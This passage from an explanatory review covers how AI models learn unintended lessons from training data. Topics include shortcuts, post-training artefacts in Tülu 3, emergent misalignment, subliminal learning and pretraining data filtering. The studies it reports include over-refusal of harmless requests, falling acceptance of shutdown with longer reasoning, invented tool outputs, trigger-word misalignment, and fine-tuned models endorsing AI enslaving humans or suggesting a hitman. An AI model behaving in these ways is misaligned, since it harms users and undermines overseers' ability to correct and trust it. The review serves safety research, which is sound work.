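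Targeted training had a much larger effect. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on generated pictures that contained misleading features. Its accuracy on tests with correlations that had not appeared in this training rose from 35.2 to 78.4 percent, which suggests that it had learned something more general than which specific shortcuts to avoid.

But its accuracy on ordinary questions fell 14 points, from 81.2 to 67.2 percent. The researchers suggest that models normally get some of their performance from shortcuts. Another possibility is that the model learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which was wrong in every fine-tuning example but is usually right elsewhere. Mixing ordinary questions into the fine-tuning data reduced the drop to about 7 points, but accuracy on the misleading questions then reached only 64.8 percent.

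### False statements and stray words

Language models can learn spurious correlations from text alone. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) added an artificial link between family names and personal attributes to a model's training data. The model then gave confident false answers that fitted the link. Fine-tuning the model to decline questions it could not answer became ineffective when the link was strong.

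*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measures how size affects a related weakness, which the researchers call contextual entrainment. A language model tends to favour words that have already appeared in its prompt, even if they are irrelevant to the question. This is usually sensible, because words in a text often recur.

They gave models unfinished statements of fact, such as "The capital of Germany is", and placed different text in front. One version was a false statement, that the capital of Germany is Munich. Another was a single random word, such as "calculator". They then calculated

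Δ = score of the word with the added text − score of the word without it

where the score is the number that a model assigns to each possible next word before it converts these numbers into probabilities. A higher Δ means that the added text made the model favour the word more.

In the Cerebras-GPT family, Δ for the false answer fell from 9.69 in the smallest model (111 million parameters) to 2.30 in the largest (13 billion), while Δ for the random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. Both trends also appeared in a second family, Pythia. The researchers suggest that larger models are better both at copying patterns and at rejecting claims that conflict with what they have learned. A random word contains no claim to reject, so only the copying would affect its Δ.

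The largest model was thus about four times as resistant to the false statement and more than twice as sensitive to the random word. These ratios compare changes in scores, not error rates. An increase of 1.97 in the score makes a word about seven times as likely relative to a word whose score has not changed, compared with about twice as likely for an increase of 0.82. Because "calculator" starts with a tiny probability of being named as a capital city, even the largest model would rarely give that answer. False statements still affected this model slightly more than random words did. The models are old and small by current standards and had no post-training.

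### Does longer reasoning help?

More computation at inference might help where size does not, since a model that reasons before answering could notice that the sun is shining on the umbrella. Yang and colleagues tested this by asking three models to think step by step. GPT-4o improved from 16.1 to 25.0 percent, but the other two did not improve. An explicit warning about misleading features helped more, raising all three to between 42 and 52 percent.

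Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. In one task, a model had to predict 500 students' grades on a scale from 0 to 10, using facts such as their hours of study, hours of sleep and stress levels. Hours of study had by far the strongest correlation with the real grades (0.73).

With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 predicted grades mainly from study hours. With a larger reasoning budget, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which are plausible but weaker predictors, and its errors grew. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini also got steadily worse with longer reasoning, as did DeepSeek R1 to some extent. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B improved, while Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 showed no clear trend.

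Including 8 or 16 other students with their real grades in the prompt largely corrected the problem. With these examples, every model made smaller errors, and Opus 4 kept relying on study hours even when it reasoned at length. The models looked for the most similar students among the examples and used their grades as a guide. A company that has cases with known outcomes may therefore be able to prevent this kind of error by including a few representative ones in the prompt.

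In a simpler task, models had to count the fruits of a person who has an apple and an orange. The prompt also included an irrelevant riddle about the probability that the fruits are particular varieties. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent as it reasoned for longer. In a version where the distraction was snippets of computer code, o3 improved when it was allowed to reason for longer.

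In some of these experiments, the researchers left the length of reasoning to the model and compared its longer and shorter answers to the same question. These comparisons are hard to interpret because a confused model may both write more and answer wrongly, so the extra length may not have caused the error. The steady declines on the grades task are stronger evidence because the researchers set the reasoning budget. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) instead follows a single chain of reasoning and checks at each step whether the answer is correct.

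Longer reasoning also changed how models answered when Gema and colleagues asked whether they would accept being switched off. As the reasoning budget grew, the share of answers expressing acceptance fell from 60 to 47 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose slightly, from 72 to 76 percent, for o3. Most other safety questions showed no clear trend. The researchers also found that longer reasoning mostly did not hurt performance on tasks where larger models do worse than smaller ones, so a test for one problem may miss the other.

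All nine models in the study date from the first half of 2025, and there seems to be no published repeat on 2026 models. Newer evidence from a different task is more favourable. *FutureSim* (2026) tests how well agents forecast world events. It found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became more accurate as its reasoning effort increased up to "high", but did not improve further at the setting above that. Forecasting does not isolate misleading clues as the grades task does, so GPT-5.5 could get better at forecasting and still give too much weight to a student's sleep when predicting grades.

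## What unintended lessons do language models take from post-training data?

Researchers planted the misleading clues in tests such as UrbanCars, but post-training data contains many that got there by accident. A language model can pick these up while it learns to be a useful assistant.

Post-training usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce sample responses to prompts. Developers combine many datasets for this, each with its own purpose, such as writing code, solving mathematics problems or refusing dangerous requests. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that models tie each behaviour to accidental features of the dataset, or "chunk", they learned it from. If the prompts in a coding dataset happen to be unusually formal, the model may learn to answer formal prompts with code.

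Every bird photograph in Waterbirds has a correct label, whereas post-training examples show that a behaviour is sometimes right but rarely show where it should stop. A set of refused requests, for instance, doesn't show how dangerous a request must be before the model should refuse it. Many boundaries fit the same examples, and some depend on vocabulary or layout.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had a fault of this kind. Asked whether 5+8=13, it answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The model could evidently add, but certain wordings made it contradict itself. In tests with 20 runs per wording, it rejected "Is 2+5=7?" every time but never rejected "2+5=7?" without the "Is". It always rejected the sum after "Is it correct that" but never after "Is it true that".

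### Searching for misplaced behaviours

Murray and colleagues built a search program called SURF to find more such faults. A researcher describes a fault, such as contradicting a user who is right. The program draws up to five prompt features from a long list, such as "asks for a yes or no answer" and "contains technical content", and a language model writes a prompt with all of them. The model under test responds, and another model scores the response from 0 to 100 for how badly it shows the fault.

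The program keeps the prompts with the highest scores and gives each feature a weight:

w(a) = the sum of the scores of all kept prompts that have feature a

Suppose one feature appears in two kept prompts, with scores of 91 and 73, and another appears only in a prompt with a score of 31. The first feature has a weight of 164 (91 + 73) and the second has a weight of 31, so the program is about five times as likely to use the first in the next round. Each round typically produces 360 new prompts. The researchers usually ran 15 searches in parallel so that they would not all settle on the same fault.

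The table shows what share of the 75 prompts from each search produced the fault.

| Model | Unneeded code | Contradicting a correct user | Refusing a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 52% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15% | 39% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32% | 9% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 23% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% | 12% | 13% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 4% | 13% | 100% |
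| Tülu 3 | 47% | 85% | 97% |

These figures don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the search for failures discards most prompts that don't cause one. A figure of 100 percent means only that the search found 75 harmless requests that the model refused. A low figure could mean that the search worked badly for that fault. Newer models have since replaced the commercial ones in the table.

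The faults generally persisted across different wordings. The researchers took the 45 highest-scoring prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each one 20 times and collected 100 responses to every version. In most searches, the average failure rate was still in the tens of percent.

### Code, LaTeX and false inventions in Tülu 3

Murray and colleagues traced faults in Tülu 3 to their sources. Ai2, which has published all the model's training data, made it by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1. The supervised stage used about 940,000 examples.

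The tracing program TURF first uses a language model to list ten features of every training prompt and ten of every training response. Given a faulty response, it identifies the feature most responsible for the fault and finds the 1,000 training responses that match that feature most closely. It then counts which features are most common in the prompts paired with those responses. If one of these features also appears in the prompt that led to the faulty response, it is the suspected trigger.

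One search found that Tülu 3 answered formally worded questions with code that nobody had requested. TURF matched the code to training responses, and 831 of the 1,000 matches had prompts with very formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85 percent of those uses are in a single coding dataset. As a result, the model may respond with code when a user asks it to elucidate a point of grammar.

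A different fault made Tülu 3 less accurate at mathematics. One of its datasets supplies 6.8 percent of the supervised examples, and 23 percent of that dataset's prompts (about 14,700) use LaTeX, a notation for formulas. In the other mathematics datasets, only 0.07 percent of prompts use LaTeX (about 210 in every 300,000). In the first dataset, 65 percent of the responses also use SymPy, a Python tool for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run SymPy, so it sometimes writes the code and then invents the output.

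The researchers tested this link by adding LaTeX to mathematics questions without changing their meaning. The model's use of SymPy rose by 50 percent, and its accuracy fell because the outputs it invented were often wrong. In a similar test, the researchers laid out 1,500 logic questions like Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises. The model's responses became 70 percent shorter on average, often just one word, and its accuracy fell by 14 percent. Alibaba's Qwen2, which had different training data, was almost unaffected. A benchmark score can therefore depend partly on whether the test's formatting resembles one of the model's training sets.

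The third case started with an attempt to make the model more truthful. Tülu 3's data includes about 11,000 prompts meant to stop it from simply agreeing with users. Roughly 250 of them are questions about when someone invented something they didn't invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the sample responses correct the error. Tülu 3 learned to reject correct attributions too. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it answered that he hadn't.

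### Does changing the data remove the fault?

To test whether the examples about false inventions caused the model to reject true facts, the researchers trained versions of it with different numbers of these examples and different numbers of added questions about true inventions with correct answers. Removing the false inventions or adding true ones made the model reject fewer true facts. All the versions kept the behaviour the developers wanted, still rejecting more than 90 percent of the false claims.

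Leaving out the whole set of 11,000 prompts also lowered the rate at which the model rejected true facts, so the 250 examples were not the only cause. From the rest of the set, the model had learned a general tendency to contradict users, which the invention questions strengthened.

Tülu 3 has a harmless habit of ending its answers to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". The phrase follows 93 percent of such problems in the training data and occurs in more than 100,000 examples. Models trained without the phrase never used it, and mixing in examples without it made it less frequent. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had found the same link with a different method, by looking for features of prompts and responses that tend to occur together. That method doesn't need a faulty response to start from, so a developer could use it to check a dataset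 before training.

A model can sometimes learn an unintended lesson from very few examples. Only 220 prompts, about 0.02 percent of the supervised data, are about Tülu 3's own identity, yet the model sometimes answers that Ai2 also made other companies' models. Huang and colleagues found that small networks trained from scratch could not learn rare tasks at all. But Tülu 3 started from Llama 3.1, which already had concepts such as "the maker of an AI model", so post-training may only have had to attach a new answer to them.

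### Do larger models avoid these lessons?

Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, and all three share the same supervised data. Murray and colleagues compared them on three habits:

- giving very short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian
- leaving out any introduction before code when the prompt contains "Write a Python function"
- using a particular format for mathematical solutions when the problem includes a character's backstory

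The researchers measured how much more often each habit appeared after they added the trigger to a set of prompts. All three models had clearly learned all three habits, including the largest, which had fifty times as many parameters as the smallest. The smallest model followed the habits most consistently, but there was no obvious trend with size.

This small test covered one model family and held the data fixed, whereas a developer who scales up usually changes the data too. Results for the commercial models were mixed. Claude Opus 4.5 contradicted correct users and refused harmless requests much less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but it produced unneeded code slightly more often. The two models may also differ in post-training as well as size.

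Later stages of post-training did not reliably weaken these habits either. After supervised fine-tuning, Ai2 trained Tülu 3 on preferences between responses and then used reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Some habits grew stronger and others grew weaker, but in general they did not disappear. Tülu 3 still invented SymPy outputs after reinforcement learning on mathematics, even though that training rewards correct answers. One possible reason is that the invented outputs were sometimes right and earned the reward.

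The tracing covers only the supervised data, so it can't explain habits acquired in later stages. Each test is also a single prompt and response, usually without the standing instructions a company gives its product. When the researchers added Anthropic's published instructions to the Claude models, the faults became much less common but did not vanish. Tülu 3 was also less likely to reject true inventions when other text came before the question, even if that text consisted of examples of the fault. The model had apparently associated the behaviour with short, standalone questions. The rates could therefore be much lower in long conversations, but other faults might appear there that these tests can't detect.

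### Does the training method make a difference?

Tülu 3 went through its stages in sequence, which makes it hard to compare the methods. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, a Scale AI study by Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), directly compares supervised fine-tuning and two methods that learn from preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses responses marked as good or bad.

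The researchers built nine datasets for mathematics, questions about a document, and writing under constraints such as a maximum sentence length. In each dataset, they planted a pattern in either 10 or 90 percent of the examples. In one, the correct answers contained an irrelevant date and the rejected ones did not. In another, every correct answer to a mathematics problem was between 1 and 5. The team trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters by each method and tested them on questions without the planted patterns. The table gives average accuracy across the three sizes, first with the pattern in 10 percent of the examples and then in 90 percent.

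| Task and planted pattern | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, answers only from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Document questions, an extra word | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Document questions, always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

No method was best throughout. The preference methods did better in mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning usually did better on questions about documents, though its accuracy collapsed when most of the sample responses said the document contained no answer. A stronger pattern did not always do harm, and supervised fine-tuning became more accurate in mathematics when the restricted range covered more of the data. Most models scored close to zero in every condition on two of the three writing tasks, so those tasks provide little evidence.

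Shuieh and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more robust overall but call this inconclusive. Their "no answer" results, for example, are mixed. With supervised fine-tuning, the 70-billion-parameter model's score fell from 47.2 to 7.0 percent, while the 3-billion-parameter model's fell less, from 44.2 to 12.2 percent. With DPO, the largest model lost only 1.5 points.

The preference methods may look steadier than they are. The supervised runs went through the data three times with a learning rate (the size of each step) of 0.00002, while DPO and KTO went through it once, with rates of 0.000003 and 0.000005. DPO and KTO may therefore have changed the models less, for better or worse, which would explain why DPO's scores on document questions barely vary. The tests also measure only whether an answer is correct, so a model that had learned to insert needless dates could still score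 perfectly. A stable score therefore doesn't prove that the model didn't learn the pattern.

### From insecure code to broadly harmful answers

The habits described so far appear when a prompt resembles part of the training data. Narrow training can also change how a model behaves on subjects unrelated to that data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call this emergent misalignment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

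"Emergent Misalignment" (Betley et al., 2025) describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning to the user. As expected, the model went on to write insecure code in more than 80 percent of new coding tasks. But it also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. It said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, and suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman.

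The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions that the researchers chose because they produced interesting behaviour. The original GPT-4o gave none. Another model judged the answers, and the researchers excluded incoherent ones. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6 percent on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. That is still a large change for a model whose new training contained only code.

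Models did not become broadly misaligned when they were trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Both insecure datasets contained the same flaws, but the assistant appeared to be harming an unsuspecting user only in the original one. Betley and colleagues therefore think that the intent implied by the examples matters more than their content.

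*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats this as a spurious correlation. Every example selected for the dataset shows both a task (writing vulnerable code) and a persona (a malicious assistant). A model that writes bad code but is otherwise helpful would therefore fit the 6,000 examples as well as one that is malicious in general. This is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described, but here it matters much more which rule the model learns. Stating a reason for the insecure code breaks the correlation, because the examples no longer suggest a malicious assistant.

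Other researchers have produced the effect without insecure code, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded. The effect doesn't depend on earlier post-training, since Betley and colleagues also found it in a model that had previously only been pretrained. But a few bad examples in a large dataset may not be enough to cause it. Research that they cite found that at least 75 percent of the code examples had to be insecure.

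Ordinary safety tests could miss the problem because models trained on insecure code usually still refuse openly harmful requests. They also give misaligned answers more often when a question asks for the answer in a code format like that of the training data. The researchers also trained models that were misaligned only when a particular word appeared in the prompt. As with Tülu 3's habits, a test in the wrong format can make a model look safer than it is.

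### Are larger models more susceptible?

Emergent misalignment appears to be more common in more capable models. Betley and colleagues measured lower rates in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini than in GPT-4o, and a rate of about 50 percent in the newer GPT-4.1. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of these models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of scale. In a separate study of open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the rate rose with size in the Qwen and Llama families but not in Google's Gemma.

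Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters. They trained one version of each on insecure code and another on secure code for comparison, then repeated the training with a different random seed. The models completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 for fully aligned. The table covers the five models with a statistically significant effect in at least one run. It shows how many points lower the version trained on insecure code scored in each run.

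| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed the effect in both runs. The correlation between model size and the strength of the effect was 0.67, so size accounts for about 45 percent of the variation between models (0.67²). After fine-tuning on medical data, the correlation was 0.90. An earlier study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters found the opposite trend, but it was not statistically significant.

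Factors other than size matter too. The two DeepSeek models are equally large, but the one that had only been pretrained was less affected. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more, even after accounting for size, though they caution that such models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. A larger model may also be better at recognising what a set of examples has in common, including a malicious persona. Because that ability is useful when the examples are good, more scale alone is unlikely to remove the problem.

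### Can developers stop before the harm spreads?

Schreiber and Goldstein consider emergent misalignment avoidable because it usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, a copy of the model saved earlier had learned at least 90 percent of the task and was not measurably misaligned. In the other two, the best copies without measurable misalignment had learned 75 and 87 percent.

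Betley and colleagues doubt that stopping training early is a reliable remedy. In their tests on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, performance on the coding task was still improving after misalignment had begun to grow. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found no strong run that was better aligned and fit the training data equally well.

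*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) describes a pattern that may reconcile these results. It found that behaviour inside and outside the training domain follows a line, as Miller and colleagues found for image models, after the same kind of conversion to a bell curve. For each pair of domains, the slope was about the same across model families, sizes and common training settings. So changing those settings generally could not limit how much behaviour spread outside the training domain without also limiting what the model learned within it.

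But giving up a little performance on the task can still prevent much of the harm. Suppose, as an invented example, that the line has a slope of 1 and a height of −3. A model that shows the trained behaviour in 99 percent of cases within the domain would show it in about 25 percent of cases elsewhere. If training stopped at 93 percent, the rate elsewhere would be only about 6 percent. Stopping early can thus help even if no training schedule moves a model off the line. In the paper's experiments, however, updating only the model's last three layers could preserve the intended learning without the unsafe behaviour spreading.

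In practice, a developer may not know that there is an unintended lesson to stop. Schreiber and Goldstein compared each model with a version trained on secure code, but a clean copy of a dataset exists only if someone has already identified the fault in the original.

### Weird generalization

Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can have broad effects that are hard to predict from reading the data, which researchers have called "weird generalization". In an early case, Betley and colleagues told a model to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue 14,927 number sequences, and then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the results without that instruction. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, especially when a question had the same format as the number exercises. The sequences often included numbers with negative associations, such as 666, so the model could have picked up the persona from those.

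*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) tested a version without such obvious hints. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code to make it misaligned and had it generate number sequences. They discarded every response that contained any of 34 suspicious numbers, including 666, 911 and 187, the section of California's penal code that covers murder. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, even though a person checking them for harmful content would have found only ordinary numbers.

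## What does removing data before training achieve?

A developer who knows what a model should not learn can remove it from the data before training. This would not work for number sequences that look harmless, but instructions for growing a virus are much easier to recognise. If a model never learns something, its developer doesn't have to train it to forget it or refuse to discuss it. The hard part is finding the unwanted text among hundreds of millions of documents without also removing a lot of useful text.

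### How a filter works

The developer first defines the material to remove. People or a language model then label a sample of documents as either this material or harmless, and the developer trains a classifier on these labels. The classifier scores every document in the dataset, and the software removes those above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more of the unwanted material but also more harmless text.

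Recall is the share of the target that the filter catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless text that it removes by mistake. If p is the target's share of all documents, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

share of removed documents that belong to the target = pr / [pr + (1 − p)f]

Suppose a dataset has 100 million documents, and one in 1,000 belongs to the target. The table compares two thresholds.

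| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Target documents removed | Target documents missed | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 1% | 95,000 | 5,000 | 999,000 |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 80,000 | 20,000 | 99,900 |

With the low threshold, only 8.7 percent of the removed documents belong to the target. With the high threshold, more than half of the removed documents are still harmless, and the filter misses four times as much of the target as it does with the low one.

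Losing even 1 percent of the harmless text can matter, because the mistakes mostly affect documents that resemble the target. If the dataset has a million pages on ordinary biology and most of the mistakes are among them, the model could lose most of its training text on biology. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar problem with filters meant to remove low-quality text. The company, which develops AI models, tried the standard web filters on technical pages it had selected for training. The filters would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the text in each of three fields: science, code and mathematics.

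### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering training data could keep a language model from learning about biological threats. A quick first check flagged any document that contained at least two technical terms taken from a collection of 24,453 relevant documents. A classifier then checked the flagged documents more carefully to determine which to remove. Together, the checks used less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training.

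The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents. For a milder version, they used the classifier in the final part of training, which removed about 5 percent of documents there instead of 9 percent.

The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On the ordinary multiple-choice version,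 the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but still knew or guessed some of the answers. The filtered models showed no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

Filtering matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. Fine-tuning usually undoes other safeguards within a few hundred steps. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning the removed subject after 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about it, more than ten times what models with post-training safeguards could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, but it did not restore the knowledge that filtering had kept out. However, each of the longest attacks took only about 17 hours on two chips, so a well-funded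 group could train for much longer.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information that a user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, and combining it with filtering gave the best overall protection. But no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. An agent that can search the web might therefore find information that was removed from its training data, although the researchers point out that its user could run the same search.

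### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole news article, even though only one sentence may be about a dangerous subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens instead. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, the closest subject.

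To label tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into features that people can describe in words. They found 600 medical features in an existing model. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, and its neighbours needed to activate only one. Because this method took too much computation to run on all the training text, they trained a small classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens. The classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program.

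The experiments tested two ways of filtering the medical tokens. In loss masking, the model still reads the token but does not learn to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced biology ability less than filtering documents did. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. When users asked everyday health questions, the token-filtered models answered correctly at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Some of their answers were fluent but false, so a developer would still want the models to refuse.

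The researchers tested this by training the models to refuse health questions but answer other requests. A token-filtered model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other requests. The document-filtered model refused other requests almost as often as health questions. But the token-filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily allow one and block the other.

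Filtering is sensitive to labelling errors. When Rathi and Radford deliberately switched some labels, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold for removing text, but the model then loses more of its other knowledge. Selective gradient masking is partly a response to this problem. It trains the model on the unwanted text but restricts which parameters that text can change.

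### Does filtering work better on larger models?

Rathi and Radford measured how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, it would need about 30 times less than a model trained with document filtering and more than 7,000 times less than one trained with token removal. Both figures grew with model size.

In these experiments, training data rose in proportion to the number of parameters, so computation rose with the square of that number. A 7,000-fold reduction in computation therefore means about 1/84 as many parameters (√7,000 ≈ 84), or 21 million instead of 1.8 billion. By the same calculation, the document-filtered model was like an unfiltered one with about 330 million parameters. The smallest model in the study had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extrapolating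 the trend to models smaller than any the researchers trained.

The measure is also relative to unfiltered models. Filtered models still improved at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly than unfiltered ones. A filter can therefore become more effective by this measure even though larger filtered models know more about the unwanted subject.

Resistance to fine-tuning does not grow in the same way. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical documents, 20 percent of the training text, and counted how many tokens from medical papers a filtered model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. A model with 113 million parameters needed about 130,000 tokens. One with about 1 billion parameters needed only 100,000, even though it had trained on nine times as much text. The tokens needed fell from roughly 0.006 to 0.0005 percent of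 the pretraining text.

These numbers are tiny compared with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. A model may get better at predicting medical papers as soon as it picks up their vocabulary and style, whereas it must learn facts to answer exam questions. The studies also used different filters and subjects. A developer who says a filtered model resists tampering should therefore explain which ability the attacker tried to restore.

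Glarou and Jaggi made the models more resistant to fine-tuning by using some of the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The smallest model then needed three times as much fine-tuning as with filtering alone, and the largest needed 20 times as much, or 2.09 million tokens. The added steps hardly affected predictions on other text overall, but the largest model became somewhat worse at biology.

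None of these language models had more than 7 billion parameters. Larger ones might learn a subject from the few documents that a filter misses, as Rathi and Radford acknowledge and the experiments by Huang and colleagues suggest.

Larger models may also lose more when a filter removes harmless text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared unfiltered web text with five versions that common quality filters had cut to between 2 and 50 percent of the original. The filters helped small models, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered text when they trained on it for long enough. The researchers estimate that training on a full web collection of 240 trillion tokens could start to give better results than training on a standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ calculations, far more than today's largest training runs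 use.

The study suggests that a model trained with enough computation can learn something useful from pages that developers usually throw away. A safety filter that removes ten harmless documents for every dangerous one could therefore hurt performance more as models grow. But the filters in the study select for quality, so it doesn't show that hazardous text is safe to keep.

### Removing bad examples or adding good ones

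Filters can also target behaviour. The web contains many stories and essays about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off, and a model addressed as an AI assistant might imitate them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. One trained on ordinary web text. For another, a keyword filter removed about 9 percent of the pretraining data, including most discussion of AI. The other two trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. These documents made up about 1 percent of the training data.

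The models answered 4,174 questions by choosing between two actions, one of which was misaligned (against the intentions of the AI's developers). In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The artificial documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

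| Training text | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI, and it also worked in scenarios the examples did not cover. Doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone.

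The evidence that ordinary web text makes models misaligned is weaker. Random guessing would produce the misaligned answer half the time, so a rate of 45 percent could partly reflect the lack of a strong preference. Extra bad examples also made no difference in the other scenarios. But removing the discussion of AI lowered the rate in both groups of questions, which suggests that some of this text influenced the model.

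The difference lasted through post-training. When the researchers told the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained with good examples. Adding the examples only in the last 1 percent of pretraining was almost as effective, so a developer could try this on an existing model. Adding the examples reduced average scores on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points and did not prevent emergent misalignment.

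The models are small, and the researchers trained each version only once. A model's choice between two written options may also poorly predict what an agent would do over a long task.

Tice and colleagues suggest that the good examples worked because many describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it. A filtered model has rarely or never seen an AI face such a decision. They also cite other research which found that models with some toxic text in their training data form better internal representations of toxicity, which makes the behaviour easier to train away later. The same thing may have happened in their own experiments, where the model with extra bad examples was better aligned after post-training than the ordinary one.

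This seems to contradict the finding that token filtering made refusal training easier. Rathi and Radford think the difference is that medicine has its own vocabulary, so a filtered model can learn to refuse whenever it meets unfamiliar words. Toxic sentences often use ordinary words, so a model needs examples to learn what makes them toxic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that filtering appears to work better on broad subjects than on narrow behaviours. For spurious correlations, curated image data raised worst-group accuracy in some comparisons but not in others.

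### What gets past a filter

The misalignment that a model picked up from number sequences is an example of subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that looks unrelated to the trait. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* also showed this with harmless traits, such as a liking for owls. The effect depended on both models starting from the same or closely matched parameters, so training on text from a rival company's model is less of a concern than training on the outputs of a closely related model.

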